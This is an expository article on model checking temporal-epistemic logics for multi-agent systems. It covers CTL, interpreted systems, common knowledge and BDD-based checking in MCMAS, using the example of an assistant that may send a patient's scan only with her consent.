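# Model checking knowledge and intention in multi-agent systems, and what it can verify about consent

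## What model checking is, and why specifications mention mental states

Model checking is a family of algorithms for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a requirement written as a logical formula. Engineers use it on circuits, communication protocols, device drivers and embedded systems. They describe how the system moves from state to state and write the requirement as a formula. The algorithm then searches the states until it either confirms the formula or finds a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates it. A counterexample is often more useful than a confirmation, because most programs contain mistakes and a counterexample shows where one is.

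Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis working separately in France, started model checking in 1981 and shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. In their award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) explain that people had previously proved programs correct by hand, and that a short program could need a long proof. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1983) argued in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* that a system with finitely many states doesn't need such a proof, because a machine can inspect the graph of states directly. They thought this practical for graphs of up to a few thousand states, and later tools handle vastly larger ones.

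The early formulas concerned only time: what always holds, what can happen, and what must happen before something else. Researchers have since extended the method to formulas about what the agents in a system know and intend.

### Models, formulas and counterexamples

The usual model is a transition system. Merz's tutorial *Model Checking* defines this as a set of states, a non-empty set of initial states, a set of actions, and a relation that fixes which action can lead from which state to which. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the relation. Every state must have at least one successor, so that a run can always continue. Each state is labelled with the basic statements that are true in it, such as "program 1 has the printer". Model checking determines whether a formula f is true at state s of model M, written M, s ⊨ f.

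Computation tree logic, or CTL, is one of the standard languages for writing the specification f. The possible futures from any state branch like a tree, and each CTL operator has two letters that describe a claim about them. The first is A if the claim is about all futures, or E if it is about at least one. The second gives the timing: X for the next state, F for some state sooner or later, G for every state from now on, and U for "until".

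| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | on every path, p holds in every state | AG ¬(owns1 ∧ owns2): the two programs never have the printer at the same time |
| EF p | on some path, p holds sooner or later | EF owns1: program 1 can get the printer |
| EX p | in some next state, p holds | EX owns1: program 1 can have the printer one step from now |
| E[p U q] | on some path q comes true, and p holds in every state before that | E[¬owns2 U owns1]: program 1 can get the printer before program 2 has had it |
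| A[p U q] | the same, on every path | A[¬owns2 U owns1]: program 1 is bound to get the printer first |

Operators can be nested, as in AG(req1 → EF owns1), which means that whenever program 1 has asked for the printer, it can still get it. This formula is true even if the program waits forever on some paths. To require that the program always gets the printer eventually, a designer replaces EF with AF, "on every path, sooner or later".

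A formula of the form AG p expresses a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Since AG p is equivalent to ¬EF ¬p, a checker can test it by working backwards. It collects the states where p fails, then keeps adding states that have a transition into the collection until there are no more to add. If the collection includes an initial state, the formula is false, and the path from that state to one where p fails is a counterexample. For CTL, the running time is proportional to the size of the state graph times the length of the formula. The graph can be very large, because n processes with m states each can have up to mⁿ combined states.

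Merz's worked example is a real protocol with a real flaw. The Needham–Schroeder protocol is supposed to let two parties, Alice and Bob, set up a shared secret over a network on which others can intercept messages. Each makes up a random number for one-time use, a nonce. Alice sends Bob her name and her nonce, Bob replies with both nonces, and Alice returns Bob's nonce. Every message is readable only by the party for whom the sender encrypted it. One requirement is that if Bob has finished a run believing that the partner was Alice, an intruder has not learnt Bob's nonce:

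AG((bob_finished ∧ bob_partner = Alice) → ¬intruder_knows_nonceB)

(Merz writes this in a logic of single runs, with G where CTL has AG; for a plain invariant the two amount to the same thing.) The model checker SPIN needs only a fraction of a second to find a run that violates the protocol's authentication requirement, and the same run breaks the formula above:

1. Alice starts an honest run with the intruder, who is a legitimate user of the network, and so hands over her nonce.
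2. The intruder opens a run with Bob under Alice's name, using that nonce.
3. Bob answers with both nonces, encrypted for Alice. The intruder cannot read the message and simply forwards it.
4. Alice finds her own nonce inside, takes the message for the intruder's reply, and returns Bob's nonce encrypted for the intruder.
5. The intruder reads Bob's nonce and sends it on to Bob, who concludes that Alice is at the other end.

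Nobody noticed this attack for some 17 years after the protocol was published. Adding Bob's name to the message in step 3 stops it, and with that change Merz's model satisfies all the requirements. But the model has only three agents, allows Alice and Bob one run each, and lets the intruder remember a single message. A successful check shows that the requirements hold only for that model, so someone still has to argue that the model resembles the real system.

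### Possible worlds and modal operators

"Necessarily", "always" and "Alice knows that" are modal operators. Each attaches to a statement to make a new one, whose truth depends on situations besides the present one. The standard theory explains these operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* explains that "necessarily p" is true if p is true in every possible world. "Possibly p" is true if p is true in at least one. The operators are therefore quantifiers over worlds, like "all" and "some".

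An accessibility relation picks out, for each world, the worlds that matter for a given purpose. In the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 semantics for knowledge, an agent knows p at a world w exactly when p is true at every world accessible from w, where the accessible worlds are those that the agent's knowledge leaves open. Someone on a train may not remember turning off the stove. Their knowledge then leaves open some worlds where the stove is on and others where it is off, so they do not know that it is off, even if it is.

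CTL's operators work this way. When the worlds are the states of a transition system and the accessible worlds are the next states, "true at all accessible worlds" means "true in every next state", which is the operator AX. When the relation instead links states an agent cannot tell apart, the same definition gives an operator for knowledge. Models called interpreted systems derive that relation from the information each agent holds. BDI logics, which have operators for belief, desire and intention, use a separate relation for each attitude.

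Modal operators also differ in how many distinctions they are sensitive to, and the usual test is to substitute one expression for another. Suppose that John's only pets are his two dogs.

- "Not all John's dogs are mammals" is an extensional context. The sentence is false, and it stays false with "pets" in place of "dogs", because "not" depends only on whether the statement after it is actually true.
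- "Necessarily, all John's dogs are mammals" is an intensional context. The sentence is true, but with "pets" it becomes false, since John could have kept a canary.
- "Tom believes that he has a 40 per cent chance of getting the job" is a hyperintensional context. "He has a 60 per cent chance of not getting it" is true in exactly the same possible worlds, yet Tom may believe one and not the other.

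The job example follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), which cites framing experiments where people expected success more readily when told the odds of succeeding than when told the odds of failing.

Hintikka's clause makes knowledge intensional but not hyperintensional, so an agent knows both or neither of two statements that are true in the same worlds. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem, which is false of people. A common reply is to read "knows p" as "p follows from what the agent knows". That reading is harmless in security work, where a designer wants protection against an eavesdropper who draws every possible conclusion. It is less suitable when the agent is supposed to act on its knowledge, because the agent may never have worked out some of the conclusions that count as known.

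### Why time was not enough

The intruder's knowledge in Merz's formula is a Boolean flag. Merz wrote the model so that the flag switches to true whenever the intruder decrypts a message containing the nonce. This is reasonable for a nonce, because decryption is the only way to get it. In general, the modeller has to foresee every way of finding something out, because the flag won't switch if the intruder finds it out in a way the modeller overlooked.

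The dining cryptographers, a puzzle that David Chaum published in 1988, make the difficulty concrete. Three cryptographers learn that someone has already paid for their dinner, either one of them or the US National Security Agency, and want to find out which without exposing a colleague. Each flips a coin that only the right-hand neighbour can also see, then announces whether the two coins in view match. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" announcements means that someone at the table paid. No message carries that fact; the diners infer it. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, uses the puzzle to show what a knowledge operator adds. With K₁ for "cryptographer 1 knows that", the desired outcome for a first cryptographer who did not pay, when one of the others did, is

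K₁(paid₂ ∨ paid₃) ∧ ¬K₁ paid₂ ∧ ¬K₁ paid₃

and nobody has had to list the ways of finding out.

A deeper reason why secrecy is hard to express in temporal logic is that it involves a comparison between runs. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) defines secrecy roughly as one agent being unable to rule out any possibility for another agent's state or behaviour. For example, suppose a program has a secret input h and a visible output l, and sets l to 1 if h is 0 and to 0 otherwise. A single run just ends with a 0 or a 1 on the screen, so the leak appears only when someone compares two runs and sees that the output changed because the secret did. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) points out that standard temporal logics cannot make this comparison because their formulas refer to one path at a time. A designer who has already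 spotted this leak can write a CTL formula about this particular link between h and l, but that formula does not express the general requirement that nothing about h be revealed.

A knowledge operator makes the comparison possible by referring to other runs that the agent could not distinguish from the present one. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2014) treats this as the classical remedy and presents it alongside a newer one, proposed by Clarkson and colleagues, which is to name the runs explicitly. In their logic, HyperLTL, the requirement on the leaky program is "for all runs π and π′, if the visible inputs agree, the visible outputs agree for ever", so secrecy can be specified without mentioning knowledge. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, reports that HyperLTL and the temporal logic of knowledge can each express things that the other cannot,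 and that a stronger relative of HyperLTL covers both. Knowledge operators keep one practical advantage, since many requirements are already written in terms of knowledge.

Merz states the aim of the Needham–Schroeder authentication protocol in terms of whom Alice and Bob believe they are talking to, but has to express it by comparing two program variables. With the knowledge operator K, a designer can write directly that Bob knows that Alice knows the key is shared, by nesting one K inside another.

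Specifying a commitment takes more than operators for knowledge. A temporal formula can require that a courier program delivers a parcel on every path, but a program that delivers by accident satisfies the formula, and one that keeps trying over a dead connection violates it. The designer wants to specify that the courier aims to deliver the parcel and does not give up until it has done so or believes that delivery is impossible. The temporal operator "until" can express when the courier may stop, but the aim and the belief need their own operators. Secrecy can also involve intention, since withholding something differs from never having had occasion to mention it. According to *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026), most logical work defines a secret by who knows it and who does not, while some combines knowledge and belief with the intention to conceal.

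In these logics, saying that a program knows p makes a claim about which states the program can tell apart, and a machine can test that claim. Making it doesn't require a view about whether programs have minds. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, trace formal logics of knowledge back to the 1960s but found no model checking of multi-agent systems against such logics before the very end of the 1990s.

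### Ada's scan

Ada has had a hospital scan, and a research team wants it. A software assistant manages the file and may send the scan to the recipient described as "the trial coordinator", but only while Ada consents. She can grant consent, withdraw it and grant it again. Each time, the assistant is sent a notice over a channel that sometimes delays messages. The trial coordinator also advises Ada's insurance company.

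Whether Ada's consent is in effect when the scan goes out depends on Ada and the time, whatever the assistant's records show.

If a message withdrawing consent could still be in transit, a record that Ada consented last week may not be enough for the assistant to know that her consent still stands, even if she has not changed her mind.

Ada consented to her scan being sent to the trial coordinator, who is also her insurer's adviser. She may never have agreed to send it to anyone described as her insurer's adviser.

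## Knowledge as what an agent's local state settles

The assistant's record can show that Ada consents when she has already changed her mind. To decide whether the assistant knows that she consents, a modeller has to separate what is true from what the assistant can access, and interpreted systems do this. Lomuscio and Penczek trace these systems to three independent lines of work, which replaced the abstract possible worlds of earlier logics of knowledge with the states of a running computation.

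### The parts of an interpreted system

An interpreted system has several agents and an environment, which covers everything relevant that the agents' own states leave out. In Ada's case the agents are Ada and the assistant, and the environment is the channel that carries her notices. The modeller supplies six things:

| Part | Definition | Ada's case |
|---|---|---|
| Local states | the states each agent can be in | Ada's is c, which is 1 if her consent stands and 0 if not. The assistant's is r, which is 1 if the last notice it received grants consent and 0 otherwise. |
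| Actions | what each agent and the environment can do in one round | Ada can grant, withdraw or wait. The channel can deliver or hold. The assistant can send the scan or wait. |
| Protocol | the actions available in each local state | Ada can grant if c = 0 and withdraw if c = 1. The assistant can send if r = 1. Everything else is always available. |
| Transition function | the next global state, given the present one and everybody's actions | Granting sets c to 1 and withdrawing sets it to 0. Delivery sets r to the value that c had at the start of the round. |
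| Initial states | where runs begin | c = 0 and r = 0 |
| Labelling | which basic statements are true in which global states | "Ada's consent stands" is true where c = 1. |

*Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) describes a local state as the information an agent can access directly. Ada's local state is c and the assistant's is r. The channel needs no memory in this simple model, so a global state is a pair (c, r).

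All four pairs are reachable. If Ada grants consent at (0, 0), the system moves to (1, 0), because her notice cannot arrive before the next round. When the channel delivers the notice, the system moves to (1, 1). If Ada then withdraws, the system moves to (0, 1) and stays there while she waits and the channel holds her second notice.

### When the assistant knows that Ada consents

Write g ~ᵢ g′ if agent i has the same local state in the global states g and g′. The truth clause for knowledge is then

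M, g ⊨ Kᵢ φ if and only if M, g′ ⊨ φ for every reachable g′ with g ~ᵢ g′.

So an agent knows φ when its local state settles that φ is true. Whether the assistant knows at (1, 1) that Ada consents depends on the reachable states where r = 1, which are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Ada does not consent in the second, so K_assistant(c) is false in both. It is also false in the two states where r = 0, since Ada does not consent in one of them, (0, 0). The assistant therefore never knows that Ada consents, even at (1, 1), where she does and the record is correct, because it would have the same record if she had just withdrawn consent.

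The protocol depends only on the local state, so whatever the assistant can do at (1, 1), it can also do at (0, 1). If it can send the scan at (1, 1), it can also send it at (0, 1), where there is no consent.

Now suppose notices arrive immediately. The modeller changes one entry in the table, so that r always takes c's value at the end of the round. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are then reachable. At (1, 1), no other reachable state has r = 1, so K_assistant(c) is true. The assistant has the same memory as before, a single bit set to 1, but it knows more because fewer reachable states are compatible with that bit. A modeller who wrongly assumes immediate delivery will therefore get a wrong answer about what the assistant knows.

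The clause also covers facts that an agent infers, as the dining cryptographers do. Koleini and colleagues describe a conference reviewing system in which Alice can see how many papers each reviewer has. She can also see which papers they are, except for any she wrote. If a reviewer has five papers and Alice can see only four, she knows who is reviewing hers. The earlier tools they discuss treated knowledge as permission to read and so could not detect this kind of leak.

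### What a group knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several ways in which a group G can know something. Three of them are standard in model checking:

- **Everybody knows φ** (E_G φ) if Kᵢ φ is true for every member i.
- **φ is distributed knowledge** (D_G φ) if φ is true at every reachable state in which all the members have the same local states as now. This is what they would know if they pooled their information.
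- **φ is common knowledge** (C_G φ) if everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows φ, and so on without end. Equivalently, φ is true at every state that a chain of steps can reach from the present one, where each step joins two states that some member cannot tell apart.

At (1, 1) in the model with delayed notices, Ada and the assistant have distributed knowledge that Ada consents, because together they see both c and r. But not everybody knows it, because the assistant doesn't.

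The weaker statement "Ada consents, or the record shows that she does" separates "everybody knows" from common knowledge. At (1, 1), Ada knows it because she consents, and the assistant knows it because of its record. But Ada cannot rule out (1, 0), where her notice has not arrived. In that state, the assistant could not rule out (0, 0), where the statement is false. So Ada does not know that the assistant knows the statement, and it is not common knowledge.

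Whether people know what others know can affect what they are able to do. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses analyse, several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. If two are muddy, both say no the first time and yes the second, because each has heard the other say no. Both knew before the announcement that at least one child was muddy, but neither knew that the other knew, so they could never have worked out the answer without being told.

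### Knowledge over a faulty channel

The bit transmission protocol is a small example of how messages create nested knowledge. A sender S must send a bit to a receiver R over a channel that can lose messages but not alter them. S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. R does nothing until the bit arrives and then keeps sending acknowledgements.

Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, model this with six reachable states, three for each value of the bit. S sees the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, while R sees only what it has received. In the table, "R knows the bit" means that R knows it is 0 or knows it is 1.

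| What has arrived | R knows the bit | S knows that R knows the bit | R knows that S knows that R knows the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no |
| the bit | yes | no | no |
| the bit and an acknowledgement | yes | yes | no |

S cannot tell the first row from the second, because it is still waiting in both. R cannot tell the second from the third, because it never finds out whether its acknowledgement got through. The last column is therefore "no" in every row, and the value of the bit never becomes common knowledge.

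The receiver learns the bit over this channel, but the assistant never knows that Ada consents, because her consent can change after she sends a notice. The bit stays the same for the whole run, so an old message about it is still true.

What S learns from an acknowledgement also depends on R's protocol. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2004), in *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, checked two versions with a faulty receiver. In the first, R sometimes fails to acknowledge a bit it has received. An acknowledgement still guarantees that R knows the bit, so when one arrives, S knows that R knows it. In the second, R can acknowledge a bit it never received, so S no longer knows that R knows the bit when an acknowledgement arrives. They also define a weaker operator for what S knows on the assumption that R is working correctly, which ignores the states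 where R has broken its rules. With that operator, the formula is true in both versions.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages can produce common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. If S acknowledged the acknowledgement, R would know one more thing, but S would not know whether that message had arrived. All members of a group must gain common knowledge at once, since no member can know that φ is common knowledge while another does not. When the last message in a run arrives, at least one member is not its recipient, and that member's history is the same as if the message had been lost. So φ is common knowledge in the run with the message if and only if it is common knowledge in a run without it. Repeating this step removes every earlier message too. A fact therefore becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without communication, as when a clock that everyone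 can see strikes five.

One consequence is that two generals who communicate by unreliable messenger can never safely agree to attack together, because a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge that both are attacking. Guaranteed delivery is not enough. In an example from *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996), every message from Alice reaches Bob within a fixed time ε, but Bob cannot tell when she sent it. Alice must wait ε before she knows that Bob knows about the message, another ε before she knows that Bob knows that she knows this, and so on for ever, even if ε is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and Alice writes the time m on her message, it becomes common knowledge at m + ε that she sent it.

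In the consent model with immediate delivery, however, c is common knowledge at (1, 1). The modeller has put Ada's decision and the arrival of her notice in a single round, so nobody can be uncertain about the time between them. Fagin and colleagues discuss coarser models like this as one answer to the problem, and looser coordination requirements as another. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different definition of common knowledge for changing situations where the usual kind does not arise. The assistant has an easier task than the generals because it only needs to know that Ada consents, and she does not need to know that it knows.

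### What the agent remembers

So far the assistant's knowledge has rested on what it has in memory now. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, define three ways to build local states from an agent's observations. If agent i observes Oᵢ(s) in state s, then at step m of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … its local state is

- Oᵢ(sₘ) under the observational semantics,
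- (m, Oᵢ(sₘ)) under the clock semantics,
- the whole sequence Oᵢ(s₀), …, Oᵢ(sₘ) under perfect recall.

The clause for K is the same in all three cases.

An assistant that deletes its log shows the difference. Suppose that its log is empty at step 0. At step 1 Ada's answer arrives, which is either yes or no and which she never changes. At step 2 the assistant deletes the answer, and the log stays empty from then on. If Ada said yes, the position at step 2 is as follows:

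| Semantics | Local state | Other situations with the same local state | What the assistant knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | log empty | step 0 and every later step with an empty log, whatever Ada's answer | neither whether Ada has answered nor what she said |
| Clock | step 2, log empty | step 2 of the run where Ada said no | that Ada has answered, but not what she said |
| Perfect recall | empty, yes, empty | none | that Ada said yes |

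The observational semantics fits an assistant that has only the empty log left, because its next actions can't depend on the answer. Perfect recall is the safer assumption about an eavesdropper, who may have kept a copy of everything. It also suits agents that are supposed to use all their evidence. Al-Bataineh (2017), in *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine faults*, uses perfect recall to determine when the participants in a database transaction can know that their coordinator is cheating, since the coordinator may cheat from one round to the next.

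Halpern and Moses point out that perfect recall is useful for proving impossibility. If an agent lacks the knowledge needed for an action even when it remembers everything, no program will give it that knowledge. The consent model with delayed notices is an example. Ada may have withdrawn in the latest round, and no notice the assistant has received so far could reveal this, so K_assistant(c) is false under all three semantics. When extra memory does help, checking can require much more computation.

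### Why K is an idealised kind of knowledge

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation on the reachable states, so it divides them into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Several properties of knowledge follow.

If an agent knows φ, then φ is true, because φ holds throughout the present state's group, and that group includes the present state.

Agents also know what they know and what they don't. Kᵢ φ has the same truth value at every state in a group, because it depends on whether φ holds at all the states in that group. Agent i therefore always knows whether Kᵢ φ is true. For example, an assistant that does not know whether Ada consents always knows that it does not know, though people are often less aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

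Finally, knowledge is closed under logical consequence, as it is under Hintikka's clause. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true throughout a group, so is ψ. Agents also know anything that is true in every reachable state. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Halpern and Moses consider the extreme case of processors that have only one possible local state and so cannot distinguish any situation from any other. Even among these processors, every fact that always holds in the system is common knowledge.

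### Information or a state of mind

Whether this should be called knowledge is disputed. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, argue that it doesn't describe what is going on in the agent. They want attitudes to be computationally grounded, meaning that the states of an actual program determine whether the agent has them. Defenders of interpreted systems reply that K already meets this standard, because it depends on local states and a local state can be a list of program variables.

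Alechina and Logan answer that K also depends on a great deal outside the agent. If only one reachable global state contains the agent's present local state, and that global state has only one possible successor, the agent "knows" everything about the next state of the whole system, even if its memory represents none of it. Likewise, when r = 1, Ada's assistant knows that she consents if the channel is immediate but does not know this if the channel is slow, although its memory is the same in both cases.

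That seems right as a point about psychology. But a designer usually wants to know what an agent's information would justify it in doing, and that depends on the channel. Halpern and Moses think there is no single correct account of what it means for a processor to know something, and that different accounts suit different applications. They acknowledge that their account attributes knowledge to processors that may be unaware of it and may have computed nothing. In their view, the account makes explicit how designers already reason, as when a designer says that a sender can discard a packet once it knows the packet has arrived.

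The two kinds of result are not equally useful. If the assistant does not know that Ada consents, any program that can send the scan from that local state can send it without her consent. Knowing that she consents means the assistant has enough information, but its program may still fail to infer her consent or act on it.

It is also harder to use K inside a program than to check it from outside. A rule such as "send only if you know that Ada consents" can be circular, because what an agent knows depends on which states are reachable, and that depends on what the program does. Knapp and colleagues give the example of an agent that cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0. The agent can set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. This program has two consistent readings, one in which x can become 1 but never 3, and one in which it can become 3 but never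 1. Huang and van der Meyden note that a program has exactly one consistent reading if the agents always know the time and the knowledge conditions refer only to the present. The circularity is harmless in Ada's case anyway, because sending the scan changes neither c nor r.

### Belief that can be wrong

Belief differs from knowledge mainly in that it can be false. A logician can model this with an accessibility relation that sometimes leaves out the actual state. The agent then believes whatever is true in all the accessible states, even if it is false in the actual one. But the modeller has to say where this relation comes from, and it can't be defined as having the same local state, because the actual state would then always be accessible. Beliefs defined this way are still closed under logical consequence.

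Alechina and Logan read beliefs directly from the agent's memory, which they treat as a set of locations that each hold one of finitely many values. A fixed translation turns these values into a list of simple statements about the world, and the agent believes the statements on that list. For example, a value of 20 in the temperature sensor's location becomes the belief that it is 20 degrees outside. An agent with two sensors may have contradictory beliefs, and an agent whose sensor has failed may have no belief about the temperature.

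For Ada's assistant, the natural translation turns r = 1 into the belief that she consents. This belief is false at (0, 1) and true at (1, 1), but even at (1, 1) it is knowledge only if notices arrive immediately.

An agent in this account draws no conclusions unless the modeller adds them. Alechina and Logan think it is safe to treat beliefs as closed under inference only if the agent's own program can make the inferences and finishes making them within the time that one step of the model represents. If a program might keep making inferences forever, but the model samples its state every ten minutes, the modeller can count whatever the program derives in ten minutes as beliefs.

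Some approaches fall between a bare list and full logical omniscience. An older one adds a list of statements that the agent is aware of, and says that the agent explicitly knows φ if Kᵢ φ is true and φ is on the list. The list can be arbitrary. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song (2022) instead compute what an agent is aware of from its belief base, its stock of explicit beliefs. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) also uses the belief base to define the accessibility relation, so the modeller no longer chooses that relation separately. The explicit beliefs need not be closed under inference. *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* covers degrees of belief and includes a prototype model checker. Its case study assesses a pilot's awareness of the situation when a flight is not going normally.

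Grounded beliefs make it possible to verify real agent programs, but a proof about an agent's beliefs does not show that those beliefs are true. Alechina and Logan describe an agent whose goal is to vacuum two rooms, and they translated its program into logic. A theorem prover showed that if the agent starts in the first room with a charged battery, it is guaranteed to believe after three cycles of its program that both rooms are clean. Whether they are actually clean depends on whether its actions have the effects it expects. Similarly, a proof that Ada's assistant sends her scan only when it believes she consents would not rule out sending it at (0, 1).

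## How model checkers for knowledge work

A person can check a model with four global states by hand, but a model with 10³⁶ needs a procedure that works on any formula and a way to store sets of states without listing their members. Most model checkers for knowledge use a labelling algorithm to check formulas and binary decision diagrams to store the sets.

### Labelling states from the inside out

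CTLK is CTL with a knowledge operator for each agent. To check a CTLK formula, the algorithm starts with the smallest parts and works outwards. For each part it finds the set of reachable states where that part is true. For ¬p it takes the states where p is false, for p ∨ q it merges two sets, and for the temporal operators it follows transitions backwards. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2017), in *MCMAS*, their paper on the model checker of that name, give a procedure for Kᵢ p with three steps:

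1. Take the reachable states where p is false.
2. Add every reachable state that agent i cannot tell from one of them.
3. Take the complement. Kᵢ p is true in the reachable states that are left.

The procedure starts from the states where p is false because if even one of them looks the same to the agent as the present state, the agent does not know p.

In Ada's case with delayed notices, a global state (c, r) pairs her consent with the assistant's record. The checker first collects the reachable states round by round. It begins with (0, 0), then adds (1, 0), then (1, 1) and (0, 1). The next round adds no new states, so the search stops.

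Suppose the requirement is that whenever the record allows the assistant to send the scan, the assistant knows that Ada consents. As a formula this is AG(r → K_assistant c), and the algorithm labels its parts as follows:

| Part of the formula | Reachable states where it is true |
|---|---|
| c | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| r | (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
| K_assistant c | none |
| r → K_assistant c | (0, 0) and (1, 0) |
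| AG(r → K_assistant c) | none |

The third row comes from the three steps. Ada does not consent at (0, 0) or (0, 1). The assistant cannot tell (1, 0) from (0, 0), or (1, 1) from (0, 1), so step 2 adds (1, 0) and (1, 1), and step 3 leaves no states. The last row is empty because the system can reach a state where r = 1 from every state. The formula is therefore false in the initial state, so the model violates the requirement.

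With immediate delivery, the only reachable states are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Step 2 then adds nothing to (0, 0), so K_assistant c is true at (1, 1) and the model meets the requirement. The checker must therefore determine which states are reachable before it can evaluate K.

### Decision diagrams and masking

In *Towards symbolic model checking for multi-agent systems via OBDD'S*, Raimondi and Lomuscio show how to turn an interpreted system into Boolean functions. An agent with m local states needs log₂ m Boolean variables, rounded up, and a global state is a list of values for all the agents' variables. A set of states becomes a function that is true for exactly the members of the set. In Ada's model, the set containing (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the function c. Union, intersection and complement become "or", "and" and "not". The function can be short even when the set is very large. For example,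 in a model with 100 variables, c describes 2⁹⁹ combinations of values.

A binary decision diagram, or BDD, stores such a function as a graph of yes-or-no tests. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi use the example ¬x₁ ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃). A full tree for it has seven tests and eight answers, or 15 nodes in all. If x₁ is 0, the function is true whatever the other values are, so a single answer can replace that half of the tree. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the function is false without testing x₃. Merging the duplicate answers then leaves three tests and two answers.

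Every path through the diagram tests the variables in the same order, and that order can greatly affect the diagram's size. A diagram that checks whether two 50-bit numbers are equal needs about 150 nodes if its tests alternate between the two numbers. If it tests all of one number first, it needs a separate branch for each of that number's 2⁵⁰ possible values. A transition relation often resembles this comparison, since many variables keep their value from one state to the next. MCMAS by default places each variable beside its next-state copy, and it can change the order during a run.

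Finding the states that an agent cannot tell apart takes the most computation in the procedure for K. Raimondi and Lomuscio's original algorithm does this with a Boolean function over pairs of states, which needs two copies of every variable. Instead of building that function, MCMAS takes the BDD for a set of states X and removes the variables that the agent cannot see, which leaves a condition on only what the agent can see. It then intersects the result with the set of reachable states.

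The assistant cannot see c. With immediate delivery, the only reachable state without consent is (0, 0), written ¬c ∧ ¬r. Masking c leaves ¬r, and (0, 0) is the only reachable state that satisfies it. With delayed notices, the states without consent are (0, 0) and (0, 1), written together as ¬c. Masking c leaves no condition, so all four states qualify.

Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, write the whole computation for K as one formula:

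Kᵢ φ = ∀(variables that i cannot see) (θ → φ)

Here the Boolean function θ describes the possible states. With immediate delivery, θ is c ↔ r, and the formula for K_assistant c simplifies to r. With delayed notices, θ is always true, and the formula simplifies to "false".

A method for checking individual knowledge needs only small changes to handle group knowledge. For distributed knowledge, a checker can mask only the variables that no member of the group sees. For common knowledge of φ, it starts with the states where φ is false and adds every state that some member cannot distinguish from one already in the set. It repeats this until the set stops growing. The states outside the final set are those where φ is common knowledge.

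With delayed notices, the statement "Ada consents, or the record shows that she does" is false only at (0, 0). The first pass adds (0, 1), which looks the same as (0, 0) to Ada, and (1, 0), which looks the same as (0, 0) to the assistant. That leaves only (1, 1), where both of them know the statement. The second pass adds (1, 1), because the assistant cannot tell it from (0, 1). No states are left, so the statement is never common knowledge. The process always ends, because each pass either adds a state or is the last one.

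### MCMAS and its input language

MCMAS is an open-source program written in C++ that first appeared in 2003. Its users describe a system in ISPL, the Interpreted Systems Programming Language, whose sections closely follow the parts of an interpreted system. A sketch of Ada's case with delayed notices looks like this:

```
Agent Environment              -- the channel
  Vars: on : boolean; end Vars -- never changes
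  Actions = {deliver, hold};
  Protocol:
    (on=true or on=false) : {deliver, hold};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    on=true if Action=deliver;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Ada
  Vars: c : boolean; end Vars
  Actions = {grant, withdraw, wait0, wait1};
  Protocol:
    c=false : {grant, wait0};
    c=true  : {withdraw, wait1};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    c=true  if Action=grant;
    c=false if Action=withdraw;
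  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Assistant
  Vars: r : boolean; end Vars
  Actions = {send, nothing};
  Protocol:
    r=true  : {send, nothing};
    r=false : {nothing};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    r=true  if Environment.Action=deliver and
               (Ada.Action=withdraw or Ada.Action=wait1);
    r=false if Environment.Action=deliver and
               (Ada.Action=grant or Ada.Action=wait0);
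  end Evolution
end Agent

Evaluation
  consents if Ada.c=true;
  record   if Assistant.r=true;
end Evaluation

InitStates
  Ada.c=false and Assistant.r=false and Environment.on=true;
end InitStates

Formulae
  AG(record -> consents);
  AG(record -> K(Assistant, consents));
end Formulae
```

"Evolution" is ISPL's name for the transition function, and "Evaluation" defines the basic statements that the formulas use. Both formulas are false in this model. The first fails at (0, 1), and the second is the requirement from the labelling example.

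Ada has two ways of waiting because of a restriction in ISPL. According to the user manual, Imperial College London's *MCMAS v1.2.2*, an agent's evolution rules can refer to other agents' actions but not to their private variables. The assistant's rules depend on the value c had at the start of the round, and Ada's action reveals it, since she can withdraw or choose wait1 only if c was 1. This gives the assistant no extra knowledge, because K depends on the agent's own variables and any environment variables the modeller lets it observe, and the assistant has no variable for storing what Ada has just done.

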